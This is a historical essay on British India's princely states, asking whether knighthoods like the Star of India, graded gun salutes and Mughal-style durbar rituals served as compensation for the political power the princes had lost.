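# Imperial honours and durbars as compensation for lost power in princely India

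## What the Indian princes had lost and what they kept

The princely states were the parts of India that Britain never brought under its own law. After the revolt of 1857, the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company, the trading corporation that had conquered much of the subcontinent. For nearly ninety years, British officials governed "British India" directly, while elsewhere hereditary rulers, whom the British usually called chiefs and historians call princes, went on governing under British supremacy. The Crown gave these rulers graded gun salutes, knighthoods and places at great assemblies in Delhi. One common reading is that these honours made up for power the princes no longer had. Whether that reading holds depends first on how much power they had lost.

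The Indian States Committee (1929), an official inquiry that the princes had asked for, counted 562 states. They covered 598,138 square miles and had 68.7 million people, roughly two-fifths of the land of India (excluding Burma) and one-fifth of its population. The total number of states is misleading because 327 of them were estates that together covered 6,406 square miles, while the 108 leading states had about 86 per cent of princely territory and 87 per cent of its people. Hyderabad alone had 12.5 million people. *The Power Behind the Throne* (Keen, 2003) cites Veja-no-ness in western India, which had 184 inhabitants on three-tenths of a square mile.

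Keen puts the number of states above 600, and the line between a state and a large landed estate was partly accidental. Pillai points out in *False Allies* that Pudukkottai, with 1,200 square miles, counted as a state, while Ramnad, which had 2,000 and had once been Pudukkottai's superior, did not. Any general statement about "the princes" describes, at best, the rulers of the hundred or so larger states.

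### War, diplomacy and the succession

The princes surrendered most of their power under the Company, well before 1858, usually through subsidiary alliances. A ruler paid the Company, in cash or by signing over land revenue, to station troops in his territory and promise to defend him. As Keen explains, these troops largely replaced the ruler's own army and took their orders from the Resident, the Company's representative at his court. The Resident therefore commanded the strongest force in the state. Some princes kept sizeable armies until late in the nineteenth century, but none could use them against a neighbour.

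The princes also lost control of their diplomacy. From 1792 the Company induced some fifty-five states, one at a time, to sign treaties requiring them to conduct foreign relations, including those with neighbouring princes, only through the Resident. This prevented the princes from openly allying with one another.

The princes were most frightened by their loss of control over the succession. A Hindu ruler without a son could normally adopt one. Under Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, the Company refused to recognise a series of such adoptions and annexed the states concerned, a policy that officials called the doctrine of lapse. Dalhousie took seven states this way in seven years. Lord Canning, the Crown's first viceroy, reversed the policy after the revolt. He believed that states such as Gwalior and Hyderabad had served as "breakwaters to the storm" during it. In 1862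 the British issued sanads, written grants promising the more important rulers that Britain would recognise an adopted heir.

The princely states no longer faced extinction, but the British still controlled the succession. Every new ruler needed British approval, and the government could choose a successor if a prince died without a valid heir. Officials at the India Office in London, discussing a succession in 1875, wanted princes to regard the restoration of Indian rule as "a favour, not a right".

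Canning had also attached a condition. In a despatch of April 1860, he stated that Britain would preserve the dynasties but would intervene to stop flagrant misgovernment. British troops already protected a ruler from invasion and from his own subjects, so once Canning had given up annexation, very little remained to restrain a bad ruler. The government therefore reserved the power to restrain such a ruler itself, and to remove him.

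### Paramountcy and the Resident

British officials called their supremacy over the states paramountcy. The Indian States Committee traced it to treaties, grants, long usage and the government's own past decisions, and headed one paragraph "Impossible to define paramountcy". Only forty states had treaties, and a treaty gave little protection. In an 1800 treaty with the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, the Company disclaimed any concern with his relations, subjects or servants, over whom he was "absolute". By 1804 it had pressed him into accepting its own candidate for chief minister.

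In 1926 another viceroy, Lord Reading, told a later Nizam that British supremacy existed independently of treaties and that no Indian ruler could negotiate with the British government as an equal. He added that the government decided every dispute between itself and a state, and that a court of arbitration could only advise.

The Resident exercised this authority in the prince's capital, and a Political Agent did the same work for groups of small states. He reported to the government, gave advice and passed on orders, and many treaties bound the ruler to follow British advice. On paper this left the prince little power, but in practice the Resident was often a soldier with no administrative training who was soon posted elsewhere. Keen notes that the average political appointment in the Bombay region lasted more than four years in 1877 but just over two by 1901. The Resident's superiors gave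 him a free hand while a ruler was a child, but usually discouraged more than minimal interference once the ruler came of age.

Rulers also learned to obstruct the Resident. Pillai reports that British officials complained in 1906 of "scanty information" about Jaipur's finances, and that a Resident at Hyderabad complained in 1922 that he had not had five minutes of confidential talk with the Nizam.

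### Power at home

Inside their borders, the larger princes kept most of the powers their subjects would recognise as government. They levied taxes, ran the courts, made law, and granted offices and land. Figures that the Indian States Committee offered as proof of progress show how few formal limits the princes faced even in 1929. Of the 108 leading princes, 30 had set up a legislative council, which in most cases could only give advice. Thirty-four had separated the judiciary from the executive. Fifty-six had a fixed privy purse, a set sum for the ruler's own use, while nearly half had no such separation between the ruler's money and the state's.

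The phrase "dignity without control" is wrong for a Nizam of Hyderabad. The historian Barbara Ramusack argues in her survey of the states that many princes "remained autonomous rulers" (quoted in Sahota, *The Vanishing Prince*, 2005), and Pillai takes much the same view. The phrase fits the 286 petty states of Kathiawar and Gujarat better, because British-appointed officers exercised much of the jurisdiction there.

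Keen is less convinced of the princes' autonomy, and she makes a good objection that a state can escape British control without its prince controlling it. Between 1870 and 1909, the period she studies, British officers gave young heirs a Western education and pressed for orderly bureaucracies, but largely neglected the princes once they were adults. Power shifted to the dewan, or chief minister, and his departments. In some states the ruler had never held all the power. In Udaipur, for example, twenty-eight nobles held just over half the territory.

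Pillai's evidence of evasion and bluff shows that British Residents often failed to get their way, but it does not always show who in the palace prevailed instead. A forceful adult ruler of a large state could actually govern, while a weak ruler or a child might be nearly as powerless as the caricature of the ornamental prince.

### The deposition of Malhar Rao, 1875

Even a forceful ruler governed only as long as the British tolerated him. Baroda, in Gujarat, was one of the principal states of India, and Malhar Rao succeeded his brother as its Gaekwar, or ruler, in 1870. A new Resident, Colonel Robert Phayre, arrived in March 1873 and began to report misrule, and that winter the government sent a commission to investigate. *Report by the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, giving his View on the Conduct*, a confidential paper of April 1875, lists the commission's findings, which included torture by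 minor officials, arbitrary treatment of bankers and the abduction of women for forced labour in the palace. The government gave the Gaekwar eighteen months to reform and told him which ministers to dismiss.

The government also lost patience with Phayre, who disobeyed his instructions. On 2 November 1874 Malhar Rao asked the viceroy to remove Phayre. The same day, according to ThePrint, Phayre sent a 174-point report that described Baroda as doomed. The government decided to replace him, and while it was doing so, news arrived that someone had tried to poison him.

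Two servants at the Residency confessed and named the Gaekwar as the instigator. In January 1875 British troops went to Baroda and Phayre's successor arrested Malhar Rao, before anyone had tested the evidence. In his confidential paper, Northbrook admitted that this was "an act of war, carried out by superior force" and had no legal grounds. In a longer document later that month, the Qatar Digital Library's *Minute by His Excellency the Viceroy*, the corresponding sentence reads "an act of State, carried out by the Paramount Power".

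A commission of three British and three Indian members, among them the rulers of Gwalior and Jaipur, then heard the case in public. The Spectator could think of only one precedent, the trial of the last Mughal emperor. Buckland, in *Dictionary of Indian Biography*, records that the three British members found the Gaekwar guilty but the Indian members did not. Northbrook's government believed the charge anyway and recommended deposing him. London agreed but, according to the minute in the Qatar Digital Library, ordered Northbrook to base the decision on "general grounds" and leave the inquiry out of it.

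The proclamation, preserved in Papers Past's *Deposition of the Gaekwar of Baroda*, states that the government has not assumed the poisoning charge to be true. It deposes Malhar Rao for misconduct, gross misgovernment and inability to reform, although the eighteen months he had been given to do so had not ended.

When the British deposed Malhar Rao, he and his descendants lost all "rights, honors, and privileges" belonging to the throne. He received a pension from Baroda's revenues and had to live where the government approved. The state itself lost nothing. The British picked another member of the family for his brother's widow to adopt, and confirmed Baroda's treaties and its sanad of 1862. Keen notes that in the Company's time a deposed ruler had usually kept his titles and dignity in exile. Malhar Rao's standing was no more secure than his throne, since he lost his titles and dignity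 along with his power.

Other princes were alarmed. Northbrook thought this was partly because a prince had to confront low-born witnesses in court, an indignity that so distressed Scindia, the ruler of Gwalior, that he offered to arrange an abdication to end it. Northbrook also blamed newspaper talk of annexation and the commission's questions about the Gaekwar's payments to Residency servants for information, a practice he thought common at other courts. He did not list the most obvious reason, that the government had just seized a leading prince without legal grounds and could do it again.

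### Standing, power and "compensation"

*The English Constitution* (1867), by the journalist Walter Bagehot, is about Britain, but it offers two useful terms for describing what the princes lost and kept. Bagehot separated the "dignified" parts of a constitution, which win the population's reverence, from the "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient one. Bagehot wrote that the dignified parts "raise the army, though they do not win the battle," because a government must gain authority before it can use it, and ceremony helps it gain that authority.

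In those terms, a Nizam was both dignified and efficient in Hyderabad, but only dignified at a British assembly. Lord Lytton, Northbrook's successor as viceroy, saw how such an arrangement could serve the empire. Pillai quotes him as writing that the British needed the princes' "cordial and willing allegiance" but could not afford to give them more independent political power. Bagehot's scheme fits that reasoning well. It is less useful for understanding the princes' side of the arrangement, because Bagehot asked what a monarch's standing does for a government and said little about whether it satisfies the monarch.

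The word "compensation" combines three independent claims: that the British meant honours to replace power, that the princes accepted them as a replacement, and that honours left the princes content.

Pillai quotes an administrator who thought that the loss of real power made the maharajas "more anxious to preserve forms that yet remain of royalty". This describes the princes' attitude but doesn't show that the British planned to compensate them with honours. The dates also count against a direct exchange. Most of the treaties that took away armies and foreign relations were decades old by 1861, when the Crown founded its first order of knighthood for Indian princes. Just after the revolt, the Crown had offered them something more substantial, an end to annexation and the recognition of their heirs. Pillai objects to calling ritual a "consolation prize", since the British craved it for their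 own legitimacy. He is right that they did, but they may also have hoped that it would placate the princes.

A prince could accept a knighthood and still want his lost territory back. When the Indian States Committee sent out its questionnaire in 1928, seventy states replied. Many of the replies strayed into requests about salutes, titles and precedence, and into claims to territory that had changed hands many years before. These rulers plainly cared about rank, but they had not accepted it as full compensation for what they had lost.

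Contentment is the hardest of the three to establish, because a prudent prince would have behaved in public much like a contented one. After 1875 every prince knew what the government could do to a ruler it had given up on, so a loyal speech at a durbar, the British term for their ceremonial assemblies, is poor evidence of how the speaker felt. Private letters are better evidence, and so are the occasions when a prince took a risk by refusing an honour or spoiling a ceremony.

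## Court ritual under the Mughals and the East India Company, before 1858

Before the princes, the Mughal emperor had also kept his standing after losing his power. His ancestors had ruled most of the subcontinent, but from 1803 to 1857 he lived in his palace at Delhi under British protection, with a pension and a court but no army. He and his family protested, bargained and turned down money, often in writing, so historians have more evidence of whether ceremony satisfied him than they have for most princes. Much of the quarrel was over gold coins, robes and who had to stand, and understanding it requires some knowledge of Mughal court ritual.

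### Inside a Mughal durbar

In a durbar the emperor sat and nearly everyone else stood. Courtiers formed two wings, one on each side of the throne, and kept the space in front of it open. According to Dawn's *Past present*, a newspaper article on court etiquette, nobles and officials generally stood in one wing and religious scholars in the other. When the emperor appeared, they all made the prescribed salutes, then stood in silence with folded hands and could not move without permission.

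Nearness to the throne was a mark of favour. Jahangir, emperor in the early seventeenth century, let his son sit on a chair beside it, an exceptional honour. According to another article in Dawn, a later prince, Azam Shah, got no answer to a question and stepped forward in anger until his foot touched the throne. His father, the emperor Aurangzeb, walked out of the court. Abu'l-Fazl wrote in the *A'in-i Akbari*, his court manual of the 1590s, that kings love outward splendour because they consider it an image of divine glory.

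A man who came before the emperor acknowledged him as his superior by offering a nazr, usually a few gold coins held out on a handkerchief. The emperor might then give him a khilat, a set of clothes that in full included a turban, cloak, shirt, trousers, waist-wrap and shoes. The Association for Asian Studies' *Asia Power and Robes of Honor* traces this custom from Morocco to China and describes the robe as a personal bond in which the ruler expected to employ the man he robed, and the man expected to serve him, with his life if necessary. When the traveller Ibn Battuta reached Delhi in the fourteenth century, the sultan's attendants dressed him and his companions in new clothes before they could take their places at court. The sultan offered all of them posts in his government.

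A ruler could also use clothing to disgrace a man. After Aurangzeb won the succession war of 1657–58, he had his brother Dara paraded through Delhi in dirty, coarse cloth, without the pearls and rich turban of a prince.

By the nineteenth century the exchange had become elaborate. Reginald Heber, the Anglican bishop of Calcutta, took part in it with the emperor Akbar II on 31 December 1824, and Spear (1950), in *A History of Delhi Under the Later Mughuls*, quotes his description at length. Heber and his party bowed three times while heralds proclaimed Akbar king of kings, then repeated the bows twice as they approached. The acting Resident introduced Heber, who came forward, bowed again and held out a purse of 51 gold coins (mohurs) on his handkerchief. Akbar asked about his health and travels.

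After Heber had given five mohurs to the heir apparent, Akbar himself tied a brocade turban round the bishop's head, and Heber gave four more. In a side room, Heber's servants replaced his gown with a flowered robe edged with fur, and he walked back in while the criers called out his new titles. Akbar gave him a string of pearls and two ornaments, then a horse, and Heber acknowledged each round of gifts with five mohurs. He sent another five to the queen. In all, Heber gave 75 mohurs, an Arabic Bible and a prayer book. The Company's government paid for such offerings.

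The same exchange could turn a dangerous man into an officer of the empire. According to Spear, the Mughals normally did this when someone seized power that the emperor could not take back, and the office made that power lawful. Scindia, the Maratha ruler who controlled Delhi at the end of the eighteenth century, became the emperor's regent. The ruler of Awadh (the British wrote "Oudh"), a rich province east of Delhi, was his vizier, or chief minister. The Company had become his diwan, or chief civil officer, in Bengal in 1765. All three did largely as they pleased, though they were formally the emperor's servants.

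### How Company officials understood the exchange

Company officials made the same bows and offered the same coins, but tended to regard the offering as a transaction. The Resident's accounts listed nazrs as an expense, and in 1828–29 he and his assistants at Delhi spent 643 mohurs on them. When the Company stopped giving a particular nazr, it generally paid the emperor the cash instead.

Company officials also had reason to be nervous about presents. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn, in "Representing Authority in Victorian India" (1983), a chapter of Hobsbawm and Ranger's *The Invention of Tradition*, writes that Company employees went home with great fortunes after 1757, and that reformers in the 1780s came to treat their private arrangements with Indian rulers as corruption. Officials trained under the new rules could easily see a ruler's gift as a bribe.

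Francis Hawkins, who became acting Resident at Delhi in September 1829, took this attitude further than his superiors liked. He found giving a nazr humiliating, so he presented his first with one hand instead of two. When the heir apparent sent him flowers, he refused them, partly because he suspected that the gardener who brought them wanted a tip. He would not stand in the queen's presence. The government in Calcutta rebuked him and, according to Spear, removed him from responsibility for palace affairs. However, Michael Fisher (1990), in *The Resident in Court Ritual, 1764–1858*, found no evidence for a similar claim by another scholar.

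The emperors valued these exchanges for the money as well as the bond. They needed the income, complained when they lost it and, as Akbar did in the 1820s, gave way on etiquette in the hope of a larger pension. Their deeper difference with the Company was over what a payment could settle. The Company wanted a fixed sum to end a claim, whereas a khilat committed a man to a ruler's service in general, with no defined limit.

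### The emperor after 1803

Shah Alam II was old when the British reached him. An Afghan chief had blinded him in 1788, and Scindia's men had since kept him short of money. Lord Wellesley, the governor-general, wanted the prestige of protecting him and to keep the French and Marathas from using his name, but did not intend to become his servant. In July 1803 Wellesley promised him "every demonstration of Respect" and an adequate income.

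The Company's army defeated Scindia's troops outside Delhi on 11 September 1803. Five days later Shah Alam received its commander, Lord Lake, and on 21 September he gave Lake a high title of the empire. He had already given the highest title to Scindia. Wellesley thought the Company had rescued a pensioner, while Shah Alam saw Lake as a new general in his service, ranking just below Scindia.

The two views clashed almost at once in a dispute over money. Scindia's French commandant had left nearly 550,000 rupees with the imperial treasurer, and Lake seized the money as a prize of war. Shah Alam could not stop him, so he announced that the sum was an imperial donation to the army. Wellesley recognised the difficulty and ordered the money returned.

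The settlement that followed was generous by recent standards. Under Scindia the emperor's personal allowance had fallen to 17,000 rupees a month. The Company raised it to 60,000 and fixed the grant for the whole household at 1.15 million rupees a year. It assigned land near Delhi to produce the income, and the courts there sent death sentences to the emperor for confirmation. He still ruled inside the Red Fort, his palace, where the Resident dismounted at the gate like any courtier, walked in and stood before the throne. But the two sides signed no treaty, so the Company could withdraw these terms whenever it chose.

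Shah Alam died on 19 November 1806. His son Akbar II, guided by the women of the family, tested how much authority the court rituals still gave him. He tried to name a younger son as heir, although the British preferred the eldest. He also sent an envoy to Calcutta to invest the governor-general, Lord Minto, with a khilat, a ceremonial robe. Minto was willing to accept it in private as a token of friendship. But the envoy announced his mission publicly and let it be known that similar missions to the Indian chiefs would follow. Minto refused the robe, because accepting it in public would have made him the emperor's subordinate.

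In January 1809 Minto defined British policy as "a complimentary recognition of a nominal sovereignty". Two years later the Company's Directors in London wrote that their power was too substantial to need "borrowing from the King of Delhi any portion of authority". By then the British usually called the emperor of India the "King of Delhi".

### A second emperor in Awadh

Minto's successor, Lord Hastings, travelled north during the war with Nepal that began in 1814. He never met the emperor, Akbar II, because Akbar insisted that he present a nazr and Hastings would come only as an equal. Hastings then encouraged Ghazi al-Din Haydar, the ruler of Awadh, to stop being the emperor's vizier and become a king.

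Ghazi al-Din Haydar held his coronation at Lucknow in October 1819. Fisher's 1985 article *The Imperial Coronation of 1819* shows how much authority the emperor had already lost there. Awadh still struck coins in the Mughal style, but only the specimens sent to Delhi carried Akbar's titles and the correct year of his reign. The coins in circulation carried an old standard date and omitted his name. The rulers of Awadh were independent in practice but still submitted symbolically to the emperor, until Hastings persuaded them to stop.

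The new king took the Mughal's own title, padshah, meaning a sovereign emperor. The crown was a novelty, since crowns have almost no place in Islamic tradition. Fisher argues that the Company, Awadh and the Mughals each wanted the coronation to confirm their own view of the relationship among the three. Hastings hoped to divide the two leading Muslim courts of northern India, and Spear thinks he embittered the Mughals without lasting benefit to the British or Awadh.

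The kings of Awadh took their promotion seriously. Ghazi al-Din Haydar drew up new Persian forms of address for the Company to use in writing to him, and in 1840 one of his successors refused to accept any coins but his own at face value. Their royal status did not protect them when Dalhousie took over the government of Awadh in February 1856, this time on the ground of misrule. He first offered the last king, Wajid Ali Shah, a treaty that would let him keep his royal title, his authority inside the palace and a large pension if he gave up the administration permanently. The British rarely proposed the exchange of power for dignity so openly. Wajid Ali Shah put his turban in the Resident's hands and refused to sign, and the Company annexed the kingdom anyway.

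The king of Awadh's refusal is strong evidence against the idea that a ruler would accept honours in place of power. The evidence is limited, however, because he still had a government to lose, while the Mughals had lost theirs two generations earlier and had little left but court ceremony.

### The Company withdraws the forms

Fisher observes that ritual exchanges between rulers and Residents reflected their political relationship and, to some degree, determined it. At Delhi they mostly reflected it, as the Company dropped ceremonial forms when it no longer felt the need to be polite.

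The governor-general had presented nazrs to the emperor seven times a year through his representative, and the commander-in-chief had presented them three times a year. Hastings stopped both when he arrived in 1813 and added 6,000 rupees a year to the emperor's pension. When Lord Amherst visited Delhi on his 1826–27 tour, Akbar agreed to the kind of meeting he had refused Hastings. Amherst sat at right angles to the throne while everyone else stood, and he gave no nazr, although his staff did. Akbar had hoped this concession would raise his pension, but it did not, and when the next governor-general came in 1831, Akbar declined to meet him.

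The emperor, Akbar, then bypassed the Indian government and appealed to London. He made the Bengali reformer Ram Mohan Roy a raja and sent him there to ask for three million rupees a year instead of 1.2 million. The Directors eventually offered 1.5 million if the emperor gave up all further claims. Akbar refused, then agreed, then declined again because none of the increase would go to him personally. He died in September 1837.

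His son Bahadur Shah II had a simpler objection. *Raja Rammohun Roy and the Last Moghuls* (Majumdar 1939), a collection of official papers, includes his reply that "to demand the renunciation of all our claims, is indeed hard". He had a large family to support. A British assistant counted 1,466 members in 1840, 995 of them with stipends, and the poorer ones lived in misery. Bahadur Shah still turned down a quarter more income to keep claims that no court would ever enforce. His refusal suggests that he was unwilling to sell the claims, at least at that price. It does not make him selfless, because the same papers include an accusation that he cut his relations' allowances for his own benefit.

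The same assistant proposed spending some of the money on new regalia so that the emperor could appear in proper splendour. His superior, the British agent Thomas Metcalfe, objected that people would think "we still consider the sovereignty of India to centre in the Royal Pensioner". Officials who called the court an empty show were evidently worried about how people would interpret it.

The Company removed the emperor's name from its coinage in 1835. By 1836 it had restricted regular nazrs to its agent at Delhi, his deputy and the commandant of the palace guard. Lord Ellenborough, governor-general from 1842 to 1844, abolished the remaining nazrs as a "token of feudal submission" that no longer suited the relative positions of the two governments.

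Bahadur Shah protested that he was losing 10,000 rupees a year, and he stopped celebrating the anniversary of his accession. The Directors took his side and told Calcutta that if he objected, the agent's nazrs should continue for his lifetime. Officials in India thought this a mistake and left the passage out when they forwarded the despatch. Bahadur Shah heard of it anyway and politely asked the governor-general to have the records searched. The government had withheld the passage through the agent, and the governor-general now advised Bahadur Shah to rely only on information that came through the agent.

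In 1851 the emperor accepted 833 rupees a month instead, or 9,996 a year, which almost exactly covered his financial loss. But Spear distinguishes these nazrs from the ones that Hastings had stopped. A nazr from the governor-general implied that the British government was the emperor's subject. One from a local agent acknowledged only that the emperor was a king, and the Company had promised in 1803 to go on treating him as one.

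Bahadur Shah had only his title left when his heir apparent died in 1849. Dalhousie then proposed to let the title die with him and to move the family out of the Red Fort, which he wanted as a military post and powder store. Kaye and Malleson's *History of the Indian Mutiny*, a Victorian work with no sympathy for the court, describes the argument that followed in London. The Directors feared that the plan would offend Muslims across India. The Board of Control, the ministers who supervised them, replied that a prince with a royal title and a palace would be "a more efficient instrument" for a rebel seeking a rallying point than a prince without them. The Board won, but Dalhousie decided not to use the authority it gave him.

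Dalhousie settled for a bargain with the next heir, Fakhr-ud-din, who could become king if he left the palace. Fakhr-ud-din died suddenly on 10 July 1856. Canning, who had succeeded Dalhousie that year, then decided that the next heir would be only a prince. He reasoned that the Company had already ended the presents, the coinage and the marks of vassalage on its seals, so it could end the royal title too. He also believed, from what earlier officials had said, that hardly anyone in India still cared about the title.

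### Why the rebels of 1857 wanted him

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's army mutinied at Meerut, marched to Delhi and put themselves under the eighty-one-year-old Bahadur Shah. The rebels drove the British out of the city and proclaimed him ruler of India. According to Kaye and Malleson, Canning began to suspect that his advisers had misinformed him.

The soldiers had practical reasons for choosing Delhi. It was close to Meerut and held the chief arsenal of upper India, which Dalhousie had warned was commanded by the palace. The emperor's household also had fresh grievances over the succession. These reasons do not explain why the soldiers needed an emperor in addition to a fortress.

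The court's rituals offer a better explanation. For generations the emperor had given lawful office to men who already had armed power, and the mutineers had armed power but no lawful standing. By serving in his name, they could regard themselves as the army of India's rightful sovereign. No general or prince could offer the same thing to Hindu and Muslim soldiers from different regions, and the British had kept the emperor in a palace in the middle of Delhi. In Awadh, which the British had annexed only the year before, the rebels enthroned a young son of Wajid Ali Shah, and he acknowledged the emperor as his superior. He thereby gave up the independence from the Mughals that Hastings had promoted in 1819, because belonging to an empire was now more useful.

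Bagehot's remark about dignity and armies fits Delhi closely, except that someone else had raised the army and came to the emperor for the dignity. Supplying it gave him little command over the soldiers. His son Mirza Mughal became commander-in-chief, but Spear calls the post titular, and the soldiers largely acted independently. The emperor's office retained a power to authorise, which other people could use more easily than he could.

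A ruler could value the emperor's recognition without being willing to risk his state for it. In the late 1820s the Nizam of Hyderabad wrote to Delhi to announce his accession, sent a nazr and asked for his father's title. The British rebuked the two Residents who forwarded the letters. But in 1857 Hyderabad's ruler stood by the British instead of joining the emperor.

The British recaptured Delhi in September 1857, tried Bahadur Shah the following year as a rebellious subject and exiled him to Rangoon. Spear argues that, in strict law, the Company had been the rebel since 1773, when it stopped paying the emperor tribute from Bengal. Bahadur Shah's fall left the Crown with no rival in India as a source of titles, and in 1877 the British proclaimed Queen Victoria empress at Delhi.

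## The Star of India and the graded gun salute, 1858 to 1876

Queen Victoria addressed the princes directly in her proclamation of 1 November 1858, at the start of Crown rule. Officials had it translated and read out across the country, including in the princely states. In the text in Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria Proclamation about India*, she accepted the princes' existing treaties, said she wanted no more territory and promised to "respect the Rights, Dignity, and Honour of Native Princes as Our own".

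The 1858 proclamation did not say what the princes' rights were, and British officials went on deciding that case by case. Dignity and honour were easier to provide, and over the next eighteen years the Crown founded an order of knighthood for the princes and revised the scale of gun salutes that announced their rank. It also began reducing the salutes of rulers who displeased it.

### An order of knighthood for India

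Taylor's *Empress* (2018), a study of Queen Victoria's relationship with India, traces the idea of an Indian knighthood to the prime minister, Lord Palmerston. He suggested it to her in December 1857, during the revolt, as a way to reward loyal princes and bind them to her personally. About eighteen months later she put the idea to Canning. Her letter, quoted in the Royal Collection Trust's *Collar of the Order of the Star of India*, proposed perhaps 20 or 24 members and statutes similar to those of the Garter, the senior English order. The viceroy would invest the members himself, and they would "thus do personal homage to him", which was much what a Mughal emperor had wanted when he gave a khilat.

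Canning saw difficulties with the order. Comparable honours in India had usually come with a grant of land, which the government could not easily match. He also assumed that the Queen wanted the order for Indians only, but he learned from enquiries that Indian notables would think little of an honour reserved for Indians. The order therefore admitted Europeans from the start.

Prince Albert, the Queen's husband, designed the insignia and spent months looking for a name for the order. He preferred "Eastern Star", because a star in the east had led the three kings to do homage to the infant Christ. He told Sir Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, that this meaning "may remain concealed from the Indians" but one day be recognised in history. Canning pointed out that Indians did not think of themselves as living in the east, and that the Hindi for "star", satara, was also the family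 name of a Maratha dynasty the British had defeated. "Star of Peace" failed because the nearest Hindi words for peace meant an agreement after a war, or sleep. Albert even suggested "golden impossibility" before they settled on the Star of India.

Albert also drafted Latin mottoes. Wood and Canning replied that Latin suited the Garter, but not princes whose ancestors had been on their thrones four or five centuries before the Garter existed. The order eventually took an English motto, "Heaven's Light Our Guide". Wood and Canning evidently expected the princes to compare the new honour with what their families already had, and worried that it would look recent and foreign.

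Letters patent of February 1861 limited the order to 25 knights, and the government announced the first nineteen in June. Ten were British, including Albert, the Prince of Wales and Canning himself. Eight were the reigning rulers of Hyderabad, Gwalior, Baroda, Indore, Kashmir, Patiala, Rampur and Bhopal. Canning had insisted on choosing them for service more than for ancestry or "ancient dignity", and Taylor describes the order in these years as a roll call of loyalty, favouring chiefs who had supported the British in the revolt. The first Stars were therefore mainly rewards for recent help, and nothing in the choice of members suggests that the British meant them as compensation for lost power.

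Duleep Singh, the ninth Indian knight, had no state. He had been the boy maharaja of the Sikh kingdom in the Punjab until the British overthrew his dynasty in 1849, and had since become a Christian and come to the English court. The Queen invested him at Windsor on 1 November 1861, the anniversary of her proclamation, and wrote in her journal that she was "much pleased to decorate the good Maharajah". He is the clearest early example of a man with British honours and no power, but her journal entry is not evidence of how he felt about the honour.

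### Refusals and grievances

On the same day, Canning invested the rulers of Gwalior, Patiala, Kashmir and Bhopal with the Star of India at Allahabad. The Begum of Bhopal accepted the order but declined the special title of "Lady Knight". The other Indian members received their insignia at their own courts.

The Nizam of Hyderabad at first refused the order, saying that such awards were contrary to his religious beliefs. His refusal amazed and angered Canning. Taylor does not connect it with the portrait of the Queen on the badge. A Muslim ruler might well have objected to wearing the portrait, but the Begum of Bhopal, who was also Muslim, had gone to Allahabad to receive the order.

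The coinage offers some indirect support for the religious explanation. In 1862 the government put a new portrait of the Queen, redrawn for Indian use, on the coins of British India. Most princes with their own mints were reluctant to use her image, and Hyderabad and Bhopal in particular preferred no image at all. The Nizam may also have found religion a polite reason for avoiding an act of homage, though that is a guess. He eventually accepted, but his first answer shows that a great prince could weigh whether to take a personal honour from the Queen.

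The insignia caused a different grievance. According to Banglapedia's *Order of the Star of India*, every knight had to sign a pledge that his mantle and its accompaniments would be returned to the government when he died. The pledge offended Indian recipients because families who had received a khilat, or robe of honour, from a Mughal emperor kept it in the household wardrobe for generations as evidence of the sovereign's favour.

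In 1866 the government enlarged the Order of the Star of India and divided it into three classes, with 25 Knights Grand Commander, 50 Knights Commander and 100 Companions. It avoided the usual British title "Knight Grand Cross" and kept crosses off the insignia to avoid offending non-Christian members. The existing knights all went into the top class. Princes could now hold different ranks within the order, just as they already received different gun salutes.

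### How the gun salute worked

Firing a fixed number of cannon shots for a visiting dignitary began as a naval custom and later spread to arrivals by land. In India the British saluted a ruler when he passed through one of their military stations or attended a governor-general's durbar, and anyone within earshot could tell his rank by counting the shots.

The scale for Indian princes ran in odd numbers from 9 guns to 21. The viceroy received 31, a figure that dates from 1877, and the Queen 101, according to the Victorian Web. A ruler's place depended loosely on the size of his state, its military strength or the age of his family, according to Royal Ark's *Salute States*, a reference list of the princes and their ranks. The list for August 1947, when British rule ended, has five states at 21 guns, five at 19 and sixty at 11 or 9. Several hundred smaller states had no salute.

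A permanent salute belonged to the state, and each new ruler inherited it. The government could add guns, usually two, by granting a personal or local salute. A personal salute honoured one ruler and ended when he died, while a local salute applied only within the state's own territory. In 1947, the ruler of Kotah had 17 permanent guns and a personal salute of 19, and the ruler of Udaipur had 19 guns in the rest of India and 21 in his own state. The government could therefore please a prince with a personal salute that his heir would have to earn again, or with a local one that his rivals would not hear.

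The number of guns also decided who was a "Highness". By the end of British rule, a prince needed at least 11 to use the style, but a personal or local salute of 11 was enough. The rulers of Baria, Dharampur and Sangli, whose states had permanent salutes of nine, were Highnesses because each had a personal salute of 11. Other nine-gun rulers did not get the style until 1948, after independence.

*Gun Salutes and the Empire* (Geographic Insights, 2021) describes salutes, medals and titles as a way to co-opt the princes once the British no longer feared them, and to show each prince his standing. Royal Ark gives a more administrative explanation for the salute scale. Mughal court rank had changed constantly with a man's military command, and as princes travelled and met more often under the British, someone had to decide who took precedence. The two accounts are compatible, but the second fits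 the scale's origins better, because officials were trying to standardise it before the revolt of 1857.

### Fixing the numbers, 1855 to 1867

The Company had given salutes for years without fixed rules. In 1855 it tried to settle the numbers. Rajasthan History's *Rajputana Agency (1832-1858 A.D.)* describes the attempt in Rajputana, a region of north-western India with eighteen salute states, most of them under Rajput dynasties. Henry Lawrence, the Agent to the Governor-General there, asked his political officers for their views. Two wanted 17 guns for every ruler, and a third wanted 13. Lawrence accepted that a single number would be simpler but thought it would annoy the "older and superior rulers". He recommended 17 guns for Udaipur, Jodhpur and Jaipur, and 15 for everyone else.

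Lawrence then discovered that the ruler of Bharatpur already received 17. Cutting that number would give offence, so he moved Bharatpur into the higher group. Bikaner, Kota and Bundi were Bharatpur's equals, so he moved them up too. The amended table of August 1857 gave seven of the eighteen rulers 17 guns and the other eleven 15. Lawrence had deliberately erred on the side of generosity, and later officials faced the same pressure. They could easily raise a ruler's salute, but then had to satisfy his equals, and they could not reduce it without a quarrel.

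The tables of 1857 also gave salutes to British officers, with 13 guns for the Agent to the Governor-General and 11 for a Political Agent. Every one of these rulers therefore received more guns than the official who supervised him. This arrangement closely fits Bagehot's distinction between the dignified and efficient parts of government.

The kings of Delhi and Awadh, who had headed the Company's salute table, had lost their thrones by the time the Crown took over. Crown officials later revised the whole table. The British Library's correspondence file, *Revised Table of Gun Salutes for the Native Princes and Chiefs*, runs from January 1865 to March 1867, so the revision took about two years.

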